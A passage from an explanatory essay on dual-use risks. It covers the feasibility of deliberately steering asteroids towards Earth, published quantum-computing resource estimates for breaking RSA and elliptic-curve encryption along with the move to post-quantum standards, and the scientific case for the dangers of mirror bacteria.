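where v is the asteroid's speed. According to *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017), the distance gained or lost along the orbit is v multiplied by that fraction and by the time t since the push. The speed v cancels, which leaves

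Δs ≈ 3Δv·t

Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second ten years before it reaches the Earth moves its arrival point by about 9,500 kilometres, or one and a half times the Earth's radius.

This is a rule of thumb, since some asteroids need about ten times more or less push than the typical one (Lu 2019, *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*). The Earth's gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss, which increases the planet's effective radius as a target. At a typical approach speed of 20 kilometres a second, that radius is about 7,300 kilometres instead of 6,400. For the slower asteroid Apophis, *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) gives an effective radius of 2.16 Earth radii.

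We can use the rule to test the claim that steering an asteroid towards the Earth is not much harder than steering it away. If an asteroid is due to hit the centre of the Earth in ten years at the typical speed, a defender has to move it 7,300 kilometres, which requires changing its speed by about 0.8 centimetres a second. The defender can push it forwards or backwards, and pushing twice as hard as necessary does no harm if the asteroid holds together.

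An attacker who wanted to use an asteroid that would otherwise miss the Earth by 400,000 kilometres, about the distance to the Moon, would need a push of 42 centimetres a second, more than fifty times the defender's. The push would have to be correct to within about 2 percent, and the attacker would have to know the asteroid's orbit at least as precisely. That orbit would also have to nearly touch the Earth's, because changing when the asteroid arrives can't cause an impact if the two paths never meet.

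So the symmetry fails for an ordinary asteroid, though it comes closer to holding for the best candidates. The 60 megatons for 1991 OA equals three of the largest explosions Sagan and Ostro thought a deflection might need, and they expected even an easily moved asteroid to need several explosions. An attacker who could wait for an object like 1991 OA would need a much more accurate push than a defender, but not a much larger one.

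How accurately an asteroid can be aimed depends on the equipment. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent way to deflect an asteroid was to "herd" it with a series of smaller explosions and measure its orbit after each one. An attacker would need the same ability. *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (Harris, Boslough and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar option, in which a slow, gentle method makes fine corrections after a hard push. A single-shot impactor gives a government much less ability to aim than a system for repeated corrections, even if both could save the Earth from the same asteroid.

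Redirecting an asteroid can take a much smaller push if it passes close to the Earth before its final approach. If an asteroid flies through a small region near the Earth called a keyhole, the planet's gravity bends its path so that it returns and hits years later. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper on deflection by a hovering spacecraft, finds that a close encounter can change the required push by a factor of 100,000. This helps both defenders and attackers, but keeping an asteroid out of the keyhole is easier than steering it in.

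A chance collision is unlikely to send even Apophis into Earth. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach* considers a small natural asteroid striking Apophis, and finds that only about 5 percent of sufficiently strong pushes would point towards an Earth impact. An attacker would choose the direction, so this figure is of little use for assessing deliberate misuse.

### DART and Hera

On 26 September 2022 NASA tried to deflect an asteroid for the first time. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos from Earth, which is much easier than detecting a tiny change in an orbit around the Sun.

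The orbit had taken about 12 hours, and the impact shortened it by 33 minutes. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that DART had slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres a second. Much of the push came from debris that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, like the exhaust of a rocket. In a simplified form,

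Δv = βmU/M

where m and U are the spacecraft's mass and speed, M is the asteroid's mass, and β measures how much the debris adds. If β is 1, the debris adds nothing, and if it is above 2, the debris contributes more than the spacecraft. Cheng and colleagues found a β of about 3.6 if both asteroids are equally dense, and between 2.2 and 4.9 over the range of densities they thought plausible. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, have since estimated that Dimorphos is much less dense than Didymos, which puts β near the bottom of that range.

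Before the test, simulations and laboratory experiments had suggested a β anywhere from about 1 to 6. A defender could safely plan for a β of 1, because a higher value would only add to the deflection. The attacker with the asteroid at the Moon's distance would need a more precise figure. If that attacker planned for a β of 2 and got 4, the asteroid would move twice as far as intended and miss the Earth by 400,000 kilometres on the other side.

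DART also shows the limits of a single such spacecraft. If Dimorphos orbited the Sun alone, a change in speed of 2.7 millimetres a second would move its arrival point by about 2,600 kilometres in ten years, less than half the Earth's radius. Moving it by 7,300 kilometres would take almost 29 years. An asteroid one kilometre across has about 290 times the mass, so the same impact would shift it by about nine kilometres in a decade. *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids* (Ahrens and Harris, 1992) had concluded that impacts could divert objects of about 100 metres, but that larger ones seemed to need nuclear explosives. NASA tested the method suited to small asteroids, which could not cause the global catastrophe that Sagan and Ostro feared.

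The test itself was safe for the same reason. Makadia and colleagues measured a change of 11.7 micrometres a second in the pair's motion round the Sun, which shifts its position by about 11 kilometres in ten years. NASA says that DART could not have put Didymos on course for Earth.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 to examine the damage. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had made a crater, reshaped Dimorphos or left it much the same. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) quotes Patrick Michel, who leads Hera's science team, as saying the answer was "all three at once". The side that DART hit is now a flattened crater as wide as the whole asteroid, while the rest of the surface looks much as it did. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos but now tumbles. Boulders a few metres across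 surround it.

Hera has not yet measured the mass of Dimorphos, a measurement that would settle the value of β. *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* (2024) gives early 2027 as the expected date. Hera will also release two small satellites, one to study the surface and dust and the other to look inside the asteroid with radar.

An asteroid's interior affects whether a push will break it apart. Sagan and Ostro had assumed that a single push of more than about one metre a second would do so. DART's push was several hundred times smaller, yet Hera's project scientist, Michael Küppers, said in Astronomy Now's *Hera closes in on the asteroid DART impacted* (2026) that something "a bit heavier or faster" might have destroyed Dimorphos. If he is right, the old figure was far too high for a loose pile of rubble hit by a spacecraft. Defenders would then need several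 gentle pushes or a longer warning, and an attacker's task would also be harder.

### Would anyone want an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge thinks Sagan exaggerated the danger. It points out that an attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid, could use it only once, and would then wait months or years for it to arrive. Other countries could see the asteroid coming and deflect it. A large impact would also harm the attacker's own country. Anyone able to move an asteroid could more cheaply build nuclear or biological weapons. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had written that deliberate deflection might be the greatest threat to the Earth from space this century, but revised its page in December 2024 to reflect these arguments.

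The shortage is mainly of large asteroids. Founders Pledge quotes a 2002 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find an asteroid able to do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. RAND still thought that countries with nuclear arsenals would have only an academic interest in this, because a missile arrives in half an hour.

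The claim that defenders could push the asteroid away again depends on time and preparation. With only a year's notice, they would have to change its speed by nearly 8 centimetres a second, almost thirty times the change DART made to Dimorphos's speed. They would also need a deflection system ready to launch, which they would not have if everyone had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait. Somebody would also have to notice the change of course, and the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf objects in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* that surveys look for new asteroids and do not recheck whether known ones have changed course.

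Several of the reassurances depend on today's technology and would weaken if a space industry grew. Mining companies might bring asteroids closer to the Earth, which would give an attacker more of them to choose from. The companies would have to deliver the asteroids to exact orbits, so precise steering would become routine, and cheaper compared with other weapons. A hostile move might at first look like ordinary traffic. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk could rise if people settled the solar system, partly because settlers on Mars would not suffer from a ruined climate on Earth.

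The other points would hold up better. The Earth will always be a small target in a large space, so missing it will remain easier than hitting it. Asteroids will remain slow unless somebody uses enormous amounts of energy to move them faster, and each can be used only once. Founders Pledge also expects that any society able to move asteroids at will would have better weapons, such as powerful energy beams. That is plausible, but it is a guess about weapons nobody has built.

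None of this rules out an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. Founders Pledge argues that armed forces seldom seek maximum damage, but admits that this is its weakest objection, since the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use and some terrorist groups have wanted mass death. Its better answer is that a contagious disease would be an easier way to cause mass death.

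### Survey first, deflect later

Sagan and Ostro recommended a survey and no deflection system until astronomers found a threatening asteroid. Governments have largely followed the recommendation for a survey. The proposed survey, called Spaceguard, would have used six telescopes to find more than 95 percent of the kilometre-sized asteroids in 30 years, for $300 million. Astronomers have since found more than nine-tenths of them, and none is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The count of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes rose from about 2,000 in 2002 to some 11,000 by the time Harris and colleagues wrote, and passed 40,000 in late 2025. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for those hard to see from the ground.

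The survey reduced the risk without deflecting any asteroids. If 95 percent of the large asteroids are known and harmless, the chance that an unknown one will hit this century falls from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000, excluding comets. But the catalogue also lists objects that somebody could divert. Sagan and Ostro wrote that once the survey was nearly complete, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and alter its orbit so that it hits the Earth.

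Governments have followed the second half of the advice less strictly. No country has a deflection system ready, and nobody has tested a nuclear one in space, where treaties forbid nuclear explosions. In 2013 NASA spent about 3 percent of its budget for near-Earth objects on studying how to stop them, according to Harris and colleagues. DART was an exception, since NASA flew it when no known asteroid threatened Earth. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the warning about misuse, because tight budgets would have produced much the same result.

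Waiting was also risky, because long warning can be assumed for kilometre-sized asteroids but not for smaller ones, most of which remain undiscovered. Harris and colleagues expect the next major impactor to be less than 300 metres across, which is still large enough to destroy a city or even a small country. A government with only a decade or two to act would want to know already how an asteroid responds to a push.

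Two international bodies set up with the approval of the United Nations now handle asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network collects observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan a response. Under its criteria, the planning group should start considering missions when an asteroid larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. In early 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 briefly rose above 1 percent, and the group met to discuss it, but further observations soon ruled the impact out.

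The group can advise but cannot order a launch. In 2015 Harris and colleagues wrote that the world was still far from agreeing who would act, who would pay and who would take responsibility for a failure. Assigning responsibility is difficult because a push that falls short can move the impact from one country to another. DART's push would produce a shift of 2,600 kilometres in ten years, roughly the distance from London to Istanbul.

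Stevenson's *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* explains that the political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks planetary defence is worth the risk but would leave it to a consortium of leading states. A consortium could share tracking data and check each planned deflection, which would make secret misuse harder. Sagan and Ostro had considered giving control to the United Nations but called the idea "wildly unrealistic at present".

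## Quantum computers and encryption, 1994 to 2026

People who protect encrypted messages cannot wait until someone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption, because an eavesdropper can copy a message today, store it, and decrypt it once that computer exists. Sagan and Ostro, by contrast, could advise waiting because a survey would give long warning of a large asteroid.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break the main kinds of public-key encryption. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Related methods let a computer check who signed a message or a software update. Banks, browsers and phones depend on both. As of 2026, nobody has built a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm on a real key.

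### Finding a period

RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each user publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. In RSA-2048, a common version, N has 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time.

Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. Pick a number g, multiply it by itself again and again, and keep only the remainder after dividing by N. The remainders eventually return to 1 and then repeat. If they first reach 1 at the r-th power, and r is even, then N divides

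gʳ − 1 = (gʳᐟ² − 1)(gʳᐟ² + 1)

and, with a little luck, each bracket contains one of the two primes.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the factoring of 77. When divided by 77, the powers of 18 leave remainders of 18, 16, 57 and so on, first reaching 1 at the 30th power. Half of 30 is 15, and the 15th power leaves 43. Subtracting 1 from 43 gives 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and adding 1 gives 44, which shares the factor 11. Starting from 15 fails because the remainders first reach 1 at the fifth power, an odd power, which has no whole-number half. At least half of all starting numbers work, so a few attempts are enough.

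For a 617-digit number, r can have hundreds of digits, and an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the sequence. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values. It can calculate the remainders for all the exponents in one pass, but measuring the result would give only one of them, at random. Shor therefore added a step, the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out the values that do not fit the repetition. A measurement then usually gives enough information to work out r.

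The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length makes the attack take only about eight times as long. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which hides a secret number in repeated additions of points on a curve. Elliptic-curve keys are typically only 256 bits long, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

Many physicists doubted that anyone could build such a machine, because qubits lose their information easily. In 1995 and 1996 Shor and others showed that a quantum computer could correct its own errors, provided they were rare enough.

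### From an algorithm to a machine

Researchers use resource estimates to gauge how large a quantum computer would have to be to break encryption. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026), by a team led from Google, gives one for the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin.

They began by writing the attack as a circuit for logical qubits, which are idealized, error-free qubits. They counted these qubits and the circuit's Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. With error correction, Toffoli gates need far more resources than most other operations, so the attack's running time depends largely on how many it uses. One version needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs 1,450 and 70 million. The main assumption at this stage is that the arithmetic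 only has to be right for most inputs.

Babbush and colleagues assume that physical qubits make an error about once in every thousand operations, which would ruin a computation of this length almost immediately without correction. The usual remedy, the surface code, spreads each logical qubit over a square patch of physical ones and repeatedly checks the patch for errors. In the layout used by Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, a patch takes 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, where d measures how many errors the patch can withstand. If d is 27, each logical qubit needs 1,568 physical ones. Babbush and colleagues store idle qubits more densely and need a total of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or about 400 for each logical one. Their estimate assumes a flat chip on which every qubit connects to four neighbours, and an error rate that stays at one in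 a thousand on a chip far larger than any that exists.

The running time depends on the control electronics, which have to read a measurement and choose the next operation. Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for this and add 50 percent for overheads, so the faster circuit takes

70 million × 15 microseconds ≈ 18 minutes

and the other takes 23. An attacker could do the first half of the work in advance, because it is the same for every key, and would then need only 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a victim's public key. A Bitcoin payment waits about ten minutes on average before it enters the permanent record, so a thief might manage to forge a rival payment in time. With electronics ten times slower, the full attack would take about three hours. The thief would miss the payment, but could still empty accounts whose public keys have been visible for years.

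### Why the figures fell

Gidney and Ekerå list earlier estimates of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, which run from 6.5 billion in 2009 to 170 million in 2019, though on differing assumptions. Their own 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. He kept the 2019 assumptions about error rate, layout and speed, so the whole reduction came from better design.

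Much of the saving was in memory. Researchers had widely assumed that an attack on an n-bit key needs at least n logical qubits, since the machine has to hold n-bit numbers. In 2024 three French researchers, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, found a method that needs only about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits. It works with remainders after division by many small primes and keeps only the leading digits of the result. The method needed about two trillion Toffoli gates, against three billion in the 2019 design, until Gidney cut its gate count more than a hundredfold. The supposed minimum of n qubits applied only to the methods people had already thought of, so it did not limit what a small machine could do.

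Gidney's smaller machine would have to run for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is nearly seven million qubit-days, and a million qubits for a week is seven million, so the total amount of computing may hardly have changed. The reduction in qubits still matters, because whoever builds the first such machine will probably find it harder to make it large than to run it for a week.

If its assumptions hold, a resource estimate is a lower bound on what an attacker could do, but never an upper bound. A ministry that took the 2019 estimate to mean it was safe until somebody owned 20 million qubits would have been wrong by a factor of 20 within six years, even with no progress in hardware. Gidney and Ekerå had warned that their figures were rough.

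The lowest recent figures also depend on different hardware. In October 2026 Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French quantum computing company Alice & Bob, estimated that 22,593 "cat qubits" could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. A cat qubit stores its value in an oscillating electromagnetic field in a way that makes one of the two kinds of qubit error very rare, so most of the error correction deals with the other kind. The estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without the rare error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 of them.

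*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, published in March 2026 by Cain, Xu and colleagues at the California company Oratomic, proposes using single atoms held in place by laser light as qubits. A machine can move the atoms during a computation so that any qubit can interact with any other, which allows error-correcting codes that fit 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones. Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error checks takes a millisecond, which is a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip but still faster than recent experiments with atoms have achieved.

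The paper's smallest machine and its fastest time belong to different designs. The smallest machine, with 9,739 atoms, would take about two and a half years to break a 256-bit curve, by the paper's formula. A machine of about 12,000 atoms would take about 264 days. Breaking the curve in ten days would require about 26,000 atoms and a way of running many operations in parallel that the authors call preliminary. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have computed with only about 500.

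| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 12,000 atoms | about 264 days |
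| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 26,000 atoms | about 10 days |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 29,588 cat qubits | about an hour |

Some specialists think the headline figures are too low. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, objects that Gidney assumed a perfect chip, and cites new results from IBM hardware on the overhead that defective qubits add. The surface code relies on a regular grid, and each dead qubit leaves a hole that engineers have to work around, usually with more qubits. If one qubit in a thousand were dead, a million-qubit chip would have a thousand holes. This is a good reason to add a margin to the estimates for chips. It applies less to machines that use atoms as qubits, because atoms are all identical and an operator can replace those that escape.

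### Mosca's inequality

A resource estimate gives the size of a machine but no date for it. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the question of timing in a form that an organisation can use. Its data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody has a machine that can break the old kind.

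Suppose a hospital must keep genetic records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to replace its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 12 years. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 25, but an eavesdropper who copied it could read it from year 12. Even switching overnight would not solve the problem, because records sent today must stay secret until year 20. A shop that also needs 5 years to switch but sends only card numbers, which expire after 3 years, is safe because the last numbers sent under the old encryption expire by year 8.

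The argument assumes that somebody is copying the data. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reprints an announcement in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing so. Signatures are less urgent, because a forger needs a quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures.

The hospital can find out x and y by asking its lawyers and engineers. But z has to be forecast, and it depends on money, talent and luck as well as physics. Instead of forecasting z, the hospital can ask whether anyone can rule out such a machine within 25 years, which the resource estimates cannot do.

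### Standards and deadlines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, opened a public competition to replace RSA and elliptic curves in 2016, when published estimates of the qubits needed for an attack were still in the hundreds of millions. It issued the first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both run on ordinary computers, and cryptographers call them post-quantum because they are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic curves after 2035.

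NIST could begin without an accurate value of z because it knew that an attack was possible in theory and that replacing encryption everywhere would take many years. The precaution was also fairly cheap, since organisations have to replace old software eventually.

The dates have since moved closer. Google set itself a target of 2029, which *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) links to progress towards a working quantum computer. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 to speed up the national transition. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's rules for sensitive government systems have a deadline of 1 January 2027.

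Some data will never migrate, so its migration time, y in Mosca's terms, is infinite. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins may lie in dormant accounts that a quantum computer could open. Many of the owners have lost their keys or abandoned the coins, so nobody can move them to a safer kind of account.

### Proving that a circuit exists

Google's researchers had published their earlier attacks on RSA in full. For their attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, they released the number of qubits and gates needed but withheld the circuits. Babbush and colleagues argue that the numbers should be public because people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs will put off defending themselves. They argue that the circuits would mainly help an attacker. Security researchers commonly give a software company a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it,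 but a cryptocurrency may need years because its users have to agree on the change.

But readers have little reason to believe a number without evidence, and a false alarm could damage a currency that depends on public confidence. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing people that a statement is true without showing them why. Their program tests the secret circuit on 9,000 additions of points on the curve, the operation that accounts for most of the attack's computation. The program generates the test inputs by scrambling the circuit's description, so the team could not pick easy ones. Anybody can verify that a circuit of the stated size passed. A circuit that got even 1 percent of inputs wrong would have had practically no chance of passing.

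The proof covers only the circuit for adding points. Calculating from that circuit how many logical qubits the whole attack needs is routine. The figures of 500,000 physical qubits and 18 minutes rest on assumptions about hardware, which no proof of this kind can check.

Sharing a conclusion without the method behind it partly answers Philippi's warning that people can repurpose an assessment. Google's team could do this because a computer can test a circuit without a person seeing it. Freitas could not have done the same for his replicators, since readers had to follow the physics to judge the result.

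The published numbers were useful without the circuits, and Cain and colleagues based their own estimate on them. Keeping the circuits secret may have achieved less. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) reports that open submissions to a public leaderboard had reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates for one point addition by 86 percent. It also cites a recent estimate that the whole attack would take 40 million Toffoli gates with about 1,450 logical qubits, compared with 70 million gates in the Google team's estimate.

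### Officials call for a faster switch

On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. They said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported the call.

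Three days later, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

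Outsiders have not been told what the discovery is, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their main guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that it may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If so, z in Mosca's inequality, the time until the encryption can be broken, could be much shorter than estimates based on counting qubits, because three decades of those estimates considered only attacks that use a quantum computer.

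The officials disclosed much less than Google had in March. Google named the curve, stated the resources the attack would need and offered evidence, but the December statements include none of these. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. If Valsorda is right, the companies also have a stronger case for secrecy than Google had, because an attacker who learned the method could use it on existing computers. Even naming the affected system might tell attackers where to look, but organisations can't decide which systems to replace first without knowing which are weak.

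### Attacks on the replacement

On 30 November, two days before the officials' announcement, Anthropic published unrelated results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. The two standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys short but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude models found a quantum attack that exploits this pattern.

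CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the standards survive. The attack gains its advantage as the blocks that make up the lattice get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix each block's size at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. At that size the new attack is far slower than the old ones and would need many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. By comparison, Google's attack on elliptic curves needs about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those lattices.

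NIST (2026) said in its statement of 3 December it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them much faster, starting with the systems most at risk. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon bring forward the dates for retiring the old algorithms.

Switching to the new systems faster makes sense even if the new lattice attack improves, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old ones. But estimates of what it would take to break the new systems could be too high, as they were for RSA. The first estimates of what Shor's algorithm would need were thousands of times too high, and researchers took thirty years to bring them down. CIRG expects somebody to improve the lattice attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Pappalardo and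 colleagues want researchers to put as much effort into attacking the new systems as they have into Shor's algorithm.

Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is secure. People trust it because capable attackers have tried to break it and failed, which is weak evidence unless they report how hard they tried. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. In the meantime, it recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends software that lets an organisation replace a broken scheme quickly, and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of encryption, even if they are less efficient.

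## Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are all mirror images of the ones in natural life. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned that such a cell could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants around the world, and recommended against creating one. They thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away.

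Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same parts in the same order, but turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use only one form of each main building block. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Whether biological molecules bind to one another depends largely on their shape, so a reversed molecule usually fails to fit its natural partner. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the first author of the warning, compares the molecules to gloves ("My left glove won't fit my right hand") in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

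If everything in a cell were reversed, its molecules would still fit each other. Given suitable food, the cell should live and divide just as the original does. But most natural enzymes, antibodies and viruses would not fit its molecules. Evolution could not produce such a cell, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

Researchers had good reasons to want a mirror bacterium. The body's enzymes quickly break down many drugs but not mirror molecules, so a mirror drug could last longer, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains. A mirror bacterium might make such drugs, and building one would show how much of biology depends on handedness. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

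Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that some of the 38 scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Most of the group doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. People who give up their own research goal are more believable than people who attack somebody else's, though they can still be wrong.

### Five claims in a chain

The scientists set out their case in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, and many of them also wrote a 299-page technical report. In the article, they argue that people will probably be able to make a mirror bacterium, that immune systems would struggle against it, that it could find food and spread through the wild, and that nobody could stop it once it had spread.

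The least doubtful claim about mirror bacteria is that someone could, in principle, make one. Chemists are making ever larger mirror molecules, biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and nobody knows of a physical law that would prevent combining the two lines of work. The date is much harder to estimate. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives 10 to 30 years, while the estimates in *The story of mirror life* (2025) range from 10 to 50, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

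Estimates of the cost vary too. The Congressional Research Service reports that finishing within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars over ten to 30 years. These figures may be compatible, since faster work costs more, but both are guesses about how the research would go. The Congressional Research Service adds that AI design tools may lower the technical hurdles, in which case the work would take less time than the longer estimates suggest.

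The claim about immunity has some experimental support. To mount a full response, immune cells cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other cells. Mirror proteins resist being cut up and do not reliably trigger antibodies. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), James Smith, one of the 38, drew an analogy to patients born without one important part of this system, who often die early in life.

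But researchers have tested only separate molecules, never a whole mirror cell. Bacteria also carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature. The chemist Ratmir Derda and colleagues have suggested that immune systems might recognise the mirror versions. Some natural bacteria have coats that contain right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine has produced antibodies against one of these coats. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* concludes that mammals would not be "completely defenseless", though the display step would probably fail. The immune response to mirror bacteria could therefore be badly weakened, but it is unlikely to be absent.

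Mirror versions of common bacteria such as *E. coli* should grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, because the natural versions grow well on these alone in the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues also hold that many natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough of these nutrients. That is less certain, because a mirror cell would have to compete with natural bacteria that can eat much more of the available food. *Microbial Primer* points out that scientists can study this safely by feeding mirror nutrients to natural bacteria, which gives them the same handicap a mirror bacterium would have in the natural world.

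The claim about spread rests partly on biochemistry and partly on analogy. Viruses that kill bacteria almost certainly could not infect a mirror cell, because a virus has to fit the molecules of the cell it infects. Mirror cells are less certain to resist the microbes that eat bacteria. Adamala and colleagues compare a mirror bacterium to an invasive species with few predators, which would evolve as it spread. The comparison is weak evidence, because most species that people carry to new places fail to establish themselves. Participants in the workshop made the related point that biologists' data suffer from survivorship bias, because they come from organisms that survived, and that a mirror bacterium might resemble the many that did not.

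Doctors might develop treatments for people, although existing drugs would probably work less well against mirror bacteria. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* describes simulations in which antibiotics bind less well to mirror molecules. The main difficulty is scale, since nobody can treat every forest and ocean. According to the technical report, as quoted by the journalist Hanks, even releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". That conclusion rests more on logistics than on chemistry, and it is convincing if the bacteria really do spread that far.

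Nobody has a reliable probability for the whole chain. The biochemist Michael Kay, another of the 38, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. A made-up example shows why the group worried anyway. Suppose that somebody has released a mirror bacterium and that each of the four claims after feasibility has a one in five chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are right is

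(1/5)⁴ = 1/625

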